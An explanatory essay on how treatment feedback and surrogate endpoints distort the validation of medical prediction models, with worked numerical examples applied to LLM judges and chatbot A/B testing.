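Doctors use prognostic models to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes the outcomes the models predict. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 500 patients have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 500 have a 5% risk. Doctors then give everyone in the 20% group a drug that halves the risk.

| | Nobody treated | 20% group treated |
|---|---|---|
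| Heart attacks in the 20% group | 100 | 50 |
| Heart attacks in the 5% group | 25 | 25 |
| C-statistic | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.056 | 0 |

The c-statistic falls because the drug has made the two groups' outcomes more alike. The model was exactly right about the risk without treatment. It predicted 100 heart attacks in the treated group, and doctors used it to prevent 50 of them. Because only the other 50 happened, the model seems to overpredict twofold. Net benefit falls to zero, which wrongly suggests that doctors would do just as well by ignoring the model and treating nobody. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success. They warn that the models that prompt the most successful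 treatment may look the least accurate.

The same thing can happen at the bank. Suppose staff review every reply that the judge rates as 20% likely to fail, and their corrections halve the failure rate. The logged failure rate for these replies will be 10%, so an engineer may conclude that the judge overestimates the risk and cut back on reviews. Unlike in the selective labels problem, no outcomes are missing. But the outcome of a reviewed reply depends on both the chatbot and the reviewer, while the judge's prediction was about the chatbot alone.

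Validators don't need to remove the effect of every treatment. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *guided* treatments, which the model is meant to help doctors decide on, from *background* treatments, which patients receive in routine care. For a chatbot, human review of flagged replies is a guided treatment, and access to account records is a background treatment. Only guided treatments make a correct prediction look wrong, but a change in background treatments can make a model less accurate in a new setting.

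Few published studies contain enough information to tell how much treatment affected the results. Of the 302 articles on cardiovascular models that Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues reviewed, 91 did not mention treatment, and only three reported changes in medication after the study began.

### Stating which treatment a prediction assumes

A predicted risk is ambiguous without a stated assumption about treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes four such assumptions. Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022), in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, used Dutch hospital records to estimate the risk under each assumption for a 75-year-old man with Covid-19 and two other medical conditions, where the treatment was intensive care. The table's last column gives the equivalent of each assumption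 for a chatbot whose replies may go to human review.

| Option | Risk within 28 days | Estimate | Equivalent for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death, with intensive care used as at present | 40% | Fails, with review used as at present |
| Composite | Death or intensive care | 46% | Fails or goes to review |
| While untreated | Death before any intensive care | 33% | Fails without going to review |
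| Hypothetical | Death if intensive care were never given | 39% | Would fail if nobody reviewed it |

Only the hypothetical risk estimates what would happen to a patient without treatment. The other three depend on the treatment decisions in the original data, so they become inaccurate when doctors change how they treat patients. If the bank used the "ignore treatment" risk, it might stop reviewing a type of reply that rarely fails only because staff always review it.

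Prosepe and colleagues found that, for 21 of 33 published Covid-19 models, the developers recommended the model for treatment decisions but had estimated a different risk from the one such decisions require.

The hypothetical risk is hard to estimate. The 39% estimate should be higher than 40%, because it describes what would happen without intensive care. Prosepe and colleagues attribute the error mostly to missing data, such as patients' breathing rates and oxygen levels. The sickest patients are presumably more likely both to enter intensive care and to die, so an analysis that lacks those measurements makes intensive care look less effective than it is.

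### Recovering the risk without treatment

The simplest way to check a prediction of untreated risk is to leave out the treated patients. Suppose doctors treat 400 of the 500 patients in the 20% group and nobody in the 5% group. Of the 100 untreated high-risk patients, 20 have heart attacks, as predicted, so the O:E ratio is correctly 1. But the c-statistic falls from 0.67 to 0.65 because fewer high-risk patients remain.

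*Inverse probability weighting* restores the original mix of patients. Each untreated patient counts as 1 / (1 − e) patients, where e is the probability that a patient with the same characteristics gets treatment. In the high-risk group e is 0.8, so each untreated patient counts as five, and the 100 untreated patients represent the original 500. The c-statistic returns to 0.67. The analyst must still exclude the treated patients, because weighting does not remove the drug's effect on their outcomes.

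Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, tested these methods on simulated patients, for whom they knew the right answer. They fitted each model to 1,000 untreated patients and validated it on 1,000 others, repeating this 10,000 times in each of 15 scenarios. In the four scenarios below, half of the validation patients received a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. Each cell gives the average O:E ratio, then the average c-statistic.

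| Who got treatment | Right answer | Treatment ignored | Treated left out | Weighted, treated left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 1.00, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.66 | 1.00, 0.67 | 1.00, 0.67 |
| More often those at higher risk | 1.00, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.63 | 1.01, 0.65 | 1.00, 0.66 |
| Nearly everyone above a set risk | 1.00, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.59 | 1.01, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.57 |
| Partly for a strong reason missing from the data | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.76, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.57 | 0.38, 0.57 |

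Excluding treated patients works fully only when treatment is random. Weighting works better than exclusion when the chance of treatment rises gradually with risk. It requires *positivity*, meaning every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Weighting becomes unreliable when nearly everyone above a risk threshold is treated, because the few untreated high-risk patients receive very large weights. In that scenario, the weighted observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio averaged 0.98, but its standard deviation across repetitions was 0.44, so a single study could easily have been far off.

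When treatment depended on something missing from the data, both corrections were less accurate than ignoring treatment. They gave O:E ratios below 0.40, while ignoring treatment gave 0.76 and the correct value was 1.00. In the heart attack example, this could happen if the 100 untreated patients were the ones who looked healthiest to their doctors. Perhaps only 10 of them would have a heart attack. Weighting would count those 10 as 50, and the model would again seem to overpredict twofold in the high-risk group. Analysts can't detect this from the weights, so they need to know how doctors decided whom to treat.

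Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues reject another possible solution, adjusting the model's intercept until its average prediction matches the new data, because it would also hide real errors in the original model, such as underestimating risk in sicker patients.

Analysts who trust their weights can also check calibration across the range of risk. *Prediction under interventions (2023)* groups patients by predicted risk, for example into ten equal-sized groups, and compares each group's average prediction with the estimated share who would have had the outcome under a stated treatment. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) shows that such a check can be valid even if the prediction model has the wrong form.

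Another approach takes the size of the treatment effect from clinical trials. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia call this pragmatic and promising in *Treatment Drop-in* (2021). If trials show that the drug halves risk, 50 heart attacks among treated patients imply about 100 if those patients had not taken it. This only works if the drug is as effective in ordinary practice as it was in the trials.

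Researchers can also simulate the untreated patients. In *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) studied 710 men with prostate cancer, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months. From these data they simulated 7,090 patients who never had the operation. A model developed without regard to surgery did well on the simulated patients, with an AUC of 0.83 and a calibration slope of 1.07. But the model and the simulation were based on the same men, only 48 of whom had developed metastases. Zugna and colleagues therefore do not count the result as external validation, and their confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the simulation.

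### Good discrimination after harmful decisions

In the heart attack example, the model helped patients and its c-statistic fell. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can also make patients worse off after deployment while its discrimination stays the same or improves.

Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy.

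In a hypothetical example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 60% of them survive six months. Another 500 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% survive with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. When the hospital starts using the model, it stops giving radiotherapy to the patients with fast-growing tumours. As a result, 100 more patients die within six months, and the c-statistic rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with the worst prognosis now survive less often.

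The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good prognosis, the c-statistic can't fall. This is true whether the hospital used to treat everyone, so that some patients lose a useful treatment, or no one, so that some patients gain one. The hospital therefore can't tell from a stable or rising c-statistic whether using the model harmed or helped patients unless it also knows what it did before.

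Calibration does change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But it also changed when doctors prevented heart attacks. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed treatment in a way that affects outcomes. A model that was well calibrated before deployment and improves outcomes must therefore be miscalibrated afterwards, so a hospital that withdrew every miscalibrated model would also withdraw the useful ones.

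Retraining a model can hide the harm caused by acting on its predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves its blood-oxygenating machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it and die. After retraining on the new records, the model predicts 0% survival, which fits the data but does not show how many patients the machine could have saved. The bank would create a similar loop if it reserved its few human agents for conversations that the judge predicted would end well.

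Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or harmful. They argue that these models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, whether or not the predictors cause it. This argument seems right for a model used only to tell patients what to expect, but it is a weaker defence of a score used to decide who gets treatment.

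### Randomising use of the model

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing such models in a *cluster randomised trial*. Researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians can see the model's predictions, then compare outcomes for all patients of the clinicians with and without access. The bank could show the judge's flags to randomly chosen support teams and compare their resolution rates with those of the other teams. This would measure the flags' overall effect on customers, which depends partly on whether staff act on the flags and whether their corrections help.

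To test whether the predictions are right, researchers need a trial that randomises treatment patient by patient. The control group provides untreated outcomes to compare with the predictions, and the analyst doesn't have to guess why anyone went untreated. A cluster trial does not provide this test, because clinicians still choose each patient's treatment.

Data from such a trial can also test a treatment rule that nobody has used. Suppose a trial had given the heart drug to a random half of each risk group. By chance, 500 patients would have received what the rule "treat only the 20% group" recommends: 250 treated high-risk patients, with 25 heart attacks, and 250 untreated low-risk patients, with 12 or 13. About 7.5% of these 500 patients would have had a heart attack, compared with 12.5% of the untreated patients in the trial. This assumes that doctors always follow the rule, so the benefit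 in practice could be smaller.

### Prognostic scores fitted on a control group

Statisticians who study treatment effects use the term *prognostic score* in a different sense, which goes back to Hansen (2008). It is a prediction of the outcome each person would have without the treatment. Analysts fit the model on the control group and then calculate the score for everyone. After an A/B test of a new prompt, for instance, the bank could predict how likely each customer was to get a resolution under the old prompt, then check whether the new prompt helps most with the hardest cases.

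This goes wrong if the team fits and tests the score on the same customers. Abadie, Chingos and West call the problem *endogenous stratification*, because the outcomes under study help determine which group each customer falls into.

Suppose the test covers 100 branches, each with two customers on the old prompt and two on the new. Every customer has a 50% chance of a resolution, whatever the branch or prompt. The team scores each branch by the share of its old-prompt customers who got a resolution. By luck alone, about 25 branches score 0, 50 score one half and 25 score 1.

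In the branches that score 0, none of the old-prompt customers got a resolution, but about half of the new-prompt customers did. The new prompt seems to add 50 percentage points in these "hardest" branches and to subtract 50 in the branches that score 1, but both effects are false. The score also appears to discriminate well among old-prompt customers, with a c-statistic of 0.875, although the branch is unrelated to the outcome. With more customers per branch the errors would be smaller, but an old-prompt customer who happened not to get a resolution would still lower their own predicted outcome.

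*Sample splitting* solves this by keeping each person's outcome out of their own prediction. The team could score each branch using one old-prompt customer and test the score on the other. About half of the second customers got a resolution regardless of the branch's score, so the false effects disappear and the c-statistic falls to 0.5. *Precise Unbiased Estimation in Randomized Experiments using Auxiliary Observational Data* (2021) describes a version that leaves out one person at a time, fits the model to everyone else and predicts that person's outcome. This avoids halving the control group.

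### What carries over to AI systems

All of these accuracy measures work for single replies or conversations. Weighting may be easier for an AI company than for a hospital. If software alone decides which replies go to review, the team can record each reply's exact probability of review, and staff can't influence the choice for unrecorded reasons. A fixed threshold would still violate positivity, because staff would review every flagged reply. But where mistakes do little harm, the team can send a random 5% of flagged replies without review and count each as 20. Doctors could rarely withhold an effective drug at random. Balcarcel and colleagues also note that medical trials can take years, by which time the model may be outdated. A busy support service could compare teams with and without flags in weeks.

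Medical validation methods assume many independent cases, which is harder to achieve with AI systems. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* cites a planned study that needed 347 patients to estimate the c-statistic precisely but 949, including 408 with the outcome, for the calibration slope. A large chatbot handles that many conversations quickly, but one outage or faulty help page can affect hundreds of them. If conversations come in groups of 20 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 conversations contain about as much information as 345 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)). If a study tests whether a score ranks whole systems correctly, each system is only one case, so the ten model versions that Han and colleagues compared would make a tiny validation study by medical standards.

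The effect of human review also varies more over time than the effect of a statin, because it depends on staffing, workload and how much reviewers trust the judge. If review halves failures in March, it may do much less in June, when reviewers have twice as many flags to deal with. Updating QRISK doesn't change patients' untreated risk, but a new version of the chatbot may fail on different questions, so the team has to measure the failure rate without review again for each version.

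Finally, developers train chatbots to score well with a judge, and QRISK has no equivalent of this training. A judge that was well calibrated before the training may be badly calibrated after it, even if customers and reviewers behave as before.

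## Surrogate endpoints: does a change in the score predict a change in the outcome?

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome to judge a treatment. Medical trials have long used them because waiting for deaths or disability can take years. When the bank judges a new prompt by its score on stored questions, the score is a surrogate for resolved problems. Medical statisticians have spent almost four decades working out when it is safe to use a surrogate, partly because doing so has sometimes gone badly wrong.

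### The surrogate paradox

Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppress irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), published in 1991, tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. Both reduced minor irregularities but increased deaths (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*).

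Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumour, but the maker must later confirm the benefit. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) counts 31 cancer drugs and nine drugs for other diseases that have lost this kind of approval. Twenty-five of the cancer drugs have lost it since 2020. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of drugs whose benefit was confirmed.

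CAST is an example of the *surrogate paradox*: a treatment improves the surrogate, people with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes, and yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a company adds daily reminders to its chatbot app, and users open the app one extra time in their first week. In past data, each extra visit was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of still using the app six months later. But 3 of those points arose because people with more free time both visit more and keep using the app longer, so an extra visit itself adds only 1 point. The reminders also annoy people, which lowers retention by 2 points, so the net effect is a 1-point loss instead of the 4-point gain the company expected.

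Two errors contribute to this result. Annoyance affects retention other than through visits, and free time confounds the relationship between visits and retention, making visits look more valuable than they are. Measuring more short-term reactions may capture the annoyance but does not remove the confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can make surrogate-based estimates too high even if the treatment's whole effect passes through the short-term measurements.

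### Prentice's criteria

Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a surrogate in 1989. In his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists as follows:

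1. The treatment significantly improves the outcome.
2. The treatment significantly improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are significantly correlated.
4. The treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer significant after adjusting for the surrogate.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. With T for treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, it is meant to establish that the surrogate carries the treatment's whole effect:

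P(Y given S and T) = P(Y given S)

One trial can rarely establish this. A result that is "no longer significant" may only mean that the trial was too small to detect the remaining effect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* names this lack of statistical power as a main difficulty.

Adjusting for a surrogate is also different from controlling it in an experiment, and a larger trial doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a new chatbot persuades more customers to tap the heart but has no effect on whether they stay with the bank. Of every 100 customers, 20 are very friendly and 90% of them stay, 40 are fairly friendly and 70% stay, and 40 are cool and 50% stay. The very friendly customers tap the heart with either chatbot, the fairly friendly ones only with the new one, and the cool ones with neither.

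| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, among customers who tapped | 90% | 77% |
| Stay, among customers who did not tap | 60% | 50% |
| Stay, all customers | 66% | 66% |

The new chatbot has no effect on anyone's decision to stay, but it looks harmful both among customers who tapped and among those who did not. This happens because customers who tap with the new chatbot are, on average, less friendly than those who tap with the old one. An analyst who adjusted for hearts would find a direct harm that doesn't exist. In other cases, the same kind of error could hide a real effect and let a bad surrogate meet Prentice's criteria. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites such common causes as a reason why meeting these criteria does not guarantee a causal link between the two effects.

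The criteria can therefore reject good surrogates as well as accept bad ones. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, credits Prentice with showing that the field needed formal standards, but suggests his definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measurement could qualify as a surrogate.

### Each trial as one data point

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues responded by pooling many trials. For each trial, the analyst calculates the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome, then plots one against the other. If the points lie close to a line, a new drug's effect on the surrogate can predict its effect on the outcome. The squared correlation between the two sets of effects, R², measures trial-level surrogacy. An R² of 0.6 means that the best-fitting line accounts for 60% of the variation in the outcome effects.

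Whether a change in a surrogate predicts a change in the outcome is a different question from whether patients with better surrogate values do better. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* holds that validation requires evidence on both. For example, irregular heartbeats predicted which patients would die but not how the drug encainide would affect them.

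The drawback is that even a trial with thousands of patients supplies only one data point. Large technology companies can collect more of these points than hospitals can. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026), which collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. But most of these experiments are too short to measure the outcomes the platforms care about most, so many companies have instead tried to predict long-term effects from data on individual users.

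### The surrogate index

The best-known method for doing this comes from economics. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The analyst first uses historical data to fit a model, μ, that predicts the outcome from short-term results S and background characteristics X. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average predictions:

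estimated long-term effect = average μ(S, X) in the treated group − average μ(S, X) in the control group

For a job-training programme in California, six quarters of employment data were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than with the measured nine-year outcomes, because a prediction from the early data leaves out variation in employment that those data can't explain.

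*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. *Unconfoundedness* requires that, given X, the choice of who gets treated is unrelated to how people would otherwise have fared. *Surrogacy*, Prentice's central condition, requires that, given S and X, treatment has no further relation to the outcome. *Comparability* requires that people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the historical data as in the experiment. Random assignment in the new experiment guarantees unconfoundedness, but not surrogacy or comparability. In the reminder example, free time and annoyance would both have distorted the index.

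The smaller standard errors can therefore give false confidence. Sigerson and colleagues' experts noted that the confidence intervals are often narrowest when the short-term measurements explain little of the long-term outcome, because the predictions then hardly vary. The intervals also don't account for the risk of confounding. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where many methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, and some got the sign wrong.

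The index also did well in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), where the effect estimated from it after the first month was indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. It was useful for choosing whom to target, whereas targeting based directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor surrogate

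Dean and colleagues tested whether more accurate predictions would solve the problem, using simulated patients whose outcome depended equally on two hidden health factors. The treatment changed only one of these factors. They trained an AI model to predict the outcome in untreated patients from a measurement of each factor, and varied how noisy each measurement was. They then estimated the treatment's effect from the model's predictions before and after treatment.

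| Measurement of the factor the treatment changes | Measurement of the other factor | Share of outcome variation predicted (R²) | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy | Exact | 0.51 | −0.53 |
| Slightly noisy | Exact | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| Exact | Very noisy | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Exact | Slightly noisy | 0.81 | −0.01 |

The models in the first and third rows predict the outcome almost equally well, but one gets the effect nearly right and the other misses most of it. The true effect, calculated from the simulation's formulas, is about 0.66, so the model with an error of −0.53 detected only about a fifth of it. The second and third rows are more worrying for anyone who picks a proxy by its accuracy. The model with an R² of 0.81 was a much worse surrogate than the one with 0.52 because it measured the relevant factor less well.

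Dean and colleagues also tried a model that predicts heart failure from electrocardiograms, with an AUC of 0.847 averaged over 15 years of follow-up. They used it to estimate how much two breast cancer treatments raise the risk of heart failure. The uncorrected estimate was more accurate for anthracyclines, which damage the heart's structure, than for trastuzumab, which is thought to act by blocking signalling pathways. The benchmark was a comparison with patients on other therapies, not a randomised trial, and only 195 patients had taken trastuzumab, so this is weaker evidence than the simulation. But it fits the same explanation, that a model can be a good surrogate for one treatment and a poor one for another.

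An LLM judge could fail in the same way. Suppose the bank's judge predicts resolution well mainly because it recognises hard questions. A new prompt doesn't change how hard the questions are, so the judge could have a high AUC on individual conversations and still miss most of what the prompt changed.

### From single conversations to whole changes

Schultzberg applies the medical approach to language-model products, treating each change to the product as a trial. Schultzberg uses two simple constructions to prove that surrogacy within a trial and surrogacy across trials are independent. The table illustrates the first construction with four changes to the bank's chatbot.

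| Change | Offline effect | Effect on outcome per point of score | Online effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each A/B test, the change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's central condition holds exactly. But the effect of a one-point increase on the outcome differs from test to test. In one test, replies may score higher because they are more complete, and in another because they are longer, which makes customers give up. A team that sees an offline effect of +1 or +2 on the score still has a 50% chance of making the outcome worse.

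In the second construction, the judge scores single replies erratically, but its errors average out over many replies, and for every change the offline effect equals the online effect. The average score is then a perfect guide to which changes to ship. Yet Prentice's condition fails in every test, because two replies with the same erratic score can differ in real quality, and the reply from the better prompt is more likely to be the better one. A team that tested only Prentice's condition could therefore reject a useful score.

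### Noise hides a real relation

The offline and online effects in the bank's log of past changes both contain sampling noise, because the bank runs each change on a limited number of stored questions and tests it on a limited number of customers. If the two sources of noise are unrelated, they weaken the squared correlation by a known amount:

observed R² = true R² × V(S) / (V(S) + N(S)) × V(Y) / (V(Y) + N(Y))

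For both the score S and the outcome Y, V is the variance of the true effects across changes, and N is the variance of the noise in measuring them. Statisticians call this weakening *attenuation*. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, the true offline effects have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the first ratio is 4/5 = 0.8. The true online effects and their noise each have a variance of 0.09, so the second ratio is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the R² computed from the log will be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that took 0.24 as the true R² might discard a useful score.

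The correction subtracts the known noise variance from each observed variance, reducing 5 to 4 and 0.18 to 0.09. The covariance between offline and online effects stays at about 0.465, because unrelated noise does not change it on average. The correction therefore raises R² from 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24 to 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements. Uncorrected estimates of R² were too low by 0.37 on average. Corrected estimates were too high by only 0.03 on average, but a typical one was still off by about 0.17. The Meta and Nubank records contain only ten or eleven versions, so a corrected estimate from them would be close to useless.

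The correction also depends on accurate noise estimates and an unselected log. If a team's reported standard errors are 20% too small, a true R² of 0.60 is estimated as 0.34, which makes the team too cautious. If the errors in the two effects are correlated at 0.3, as can happen when both are measured on the same conversations, the same R² is estimated as 0.86.

Selection can distort the estimate even more. Suppose true effects have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.5, and the team has run A/B tests only on changes with an above-average measured offline effect. The measured offline effects of those changes have a variance of about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves only 0.05, and the formula gives an R² of about 2.4, which is impossible, so the software replaces it with the nearest valid value, 1. Selection usually makes a relation look weaker, but selection followed by a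 noise correction can make a moderate surrogate look perfect. Schultzberg gives a version of the estimate that accounts for selection, but the team has to know the rule it used to choose which changes to test.

### The ship, test or kill rule

Once the team has estimated the relation, it can calculate how risky it would be to ship a change on the offline effect alone. Schultzberg assumes that true effects across changes follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means a straight-line relation with the same scatter everywhere. In the running example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points, and the prediction for a new change is:

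predicted online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (offline effect − 0.5)

The slope is the covariance divided by the observed variance of offline effects, or 0.465 / 5 = 0.093. The true online effect varies around the prediction from this slope with a standard deviation of 0.216.

Suppose the team accepts a 10% risk that a change it ships has no benefit or does harm. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the predicted online effect must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 ≈ 0.28 points. That requires an offline effect of at least 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, the team can drop any change with an offline effect below −3.02, because the chance that it would help is under 10%. The team runs A/B tests on the changes in between.

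The bank's new prompt raised the judged pass rate by two points. Based on the numbers from the running example, the prompt's predicted online effect is 0.19 points and the chance that the prompt does not help is about 19%, so the bank should run the experiment.

Under this rule, the team ships 14% of changes and kills 6% without an experiment. Among the changes it ships, about 5% fail to help, since 10% is the risk only at the threshold and most shipped changes are above it. The share it can settle depends on how strong the relation is:

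| True R² | Offline effect needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even if a score had an R² of 0.9, which would be extraordinary, more than half of all changes would still need experiments. A more precise evaluation also lowers the threshold, from 2.94 points to 2.36 if the standard error of the offline effect falls from 1 point to 0.5. Adding past changes to the log does not reduce this error, which comes from measuring the new change.

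The rule limits how often the team ships a change that doesn't help, but not how much harm such a change does. A team worried about rare but serious failures would need a different rule. The team also has to estimate the relation between score changes and outcome changes from its own log. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes and a target risk of 5%, an average of 3% of shipped changes failed to help, but the share exceeded 5% for 13% of the simulated logs.

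The assumption of a single straight-line relation is harder to check. When a fifth of the simulated changes came from a hidden group in which the score only weakly predicted the outcome, the estimated R² was nearly correct (0.34, compared with a true value of 0.33), but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, above the limit of 10%. The team would notice this only if it kept running A/B tests on some of the changes that met the rule for shipping.

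### A judge that treats the two versions differently

An LLM judge's mistakes do little harm to this method if they affect both versions equally. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct replies and 5% of incorrect ones, and the new prompt raises the true share of correct replies from 63% to 65%. The judged pass rate rises from 58.55% to 60.25%, so the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of the true 2.0. If every change shrinks by the same proportion, R² stays the same.

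Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of correct replies from the new prompt instead of 90%, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The new prompt's judged pass rate is then 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%, so a true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions would only make the team more certain of the wrong answer.

Three points is a small difference, and there is at least one known reason to expect differences like it. Language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, and a model swap could easily change how closely the replies resemble the judge's own writing, while a small prompt edit might not. If the bank knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, an observed loss of 0.25 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2. To narrow this range, people have to label a sample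 of replies from both versions. A team is likely to have labels for the old version from building the judge, but those alone can't show how the judge's accuracy differs on the new one.

### Two kinds of change that should not share a graph

With so few past changes to work from, a team may want to combine prompt edits, model swaps and new search tools in one log. Schultzberg shows that this can create a correlation between score and outcome even when there is none within each kind of change. Suppose prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 units on average, and model swaps raise both by 3. Within each kind, the effects on score and outcome each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. In a log with equal numbers of both kinds, each variance is 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so R² is 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between prompt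 edits and model swaps, which the team could already tell apart, so the score doesn't help it distinguish a good prompt edit from a bad one.

In a less extreme simulation, R² was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for the two combined. When Schultzberg applied the rule from the combined log to the second kind with a target risk of 5%, 9.8% of those changes shipped, and 10.6% of the shipped changes did not help. A rule fitted to the second kind alone would have required an offline effect of 13.5 points, and every change would have gone to an A/B test.

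Splitting the log leaves fewer changes of each kind, and a team that chose the split after seeing the results could pick whichever grouping made its score look best. Schultzberg therefore recommends fixing the groups before estimating anything. This is sensible, but it means that for a long time most teams will have too little data to use the rule.

### A test on 183 headline experiments

The only real data in Schultzberg's paper come from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. The analysis uses 183 experiments, each a pair of headlines from a different test, and excludes tests with faulty randomisation or too few views. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

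The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain such a low figure, because it would have reduced a true R² by only about a third. The fitted rule required an improvement of 134 points to ship a headline, but the largest possible improvement is 100, so every headline went to an A/B test. Splitting the experiments into ten kinds of headline change didn't reveal a clear relation either, though each kind had only 9 to 27 experiments.

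This is poor evidence against LLM judges in general. The judge rated headlines on how clearly they described the content without withholding the point to force a click, but Upworthy measured clicks, which withholding the point can often increase. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done much better. The test does provide reassuring evidence that the rule can prevent anything from shipping when the score is uninformative, but it doesn't show that the rule leads to good decisions when the score is informative.

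### Where surrogates have done well

The most encouraging evidence comes from large archives of A/B tests on products that do not involve language models. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied 200 tests of recommendation algorithms at Netflix, which compared 1,098 versions in total. For each version, the study used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. Conclusions based on the prediction agreed with those based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

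That figure is less impressive than it looks because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a rule that always answered "no significant effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The figures for launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions that would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% were also significantly better over 63 days. The prediction identified 65% of the versions that would have launched based on the 63-day test, and none of the versions it selected was significantly harmful in that test.

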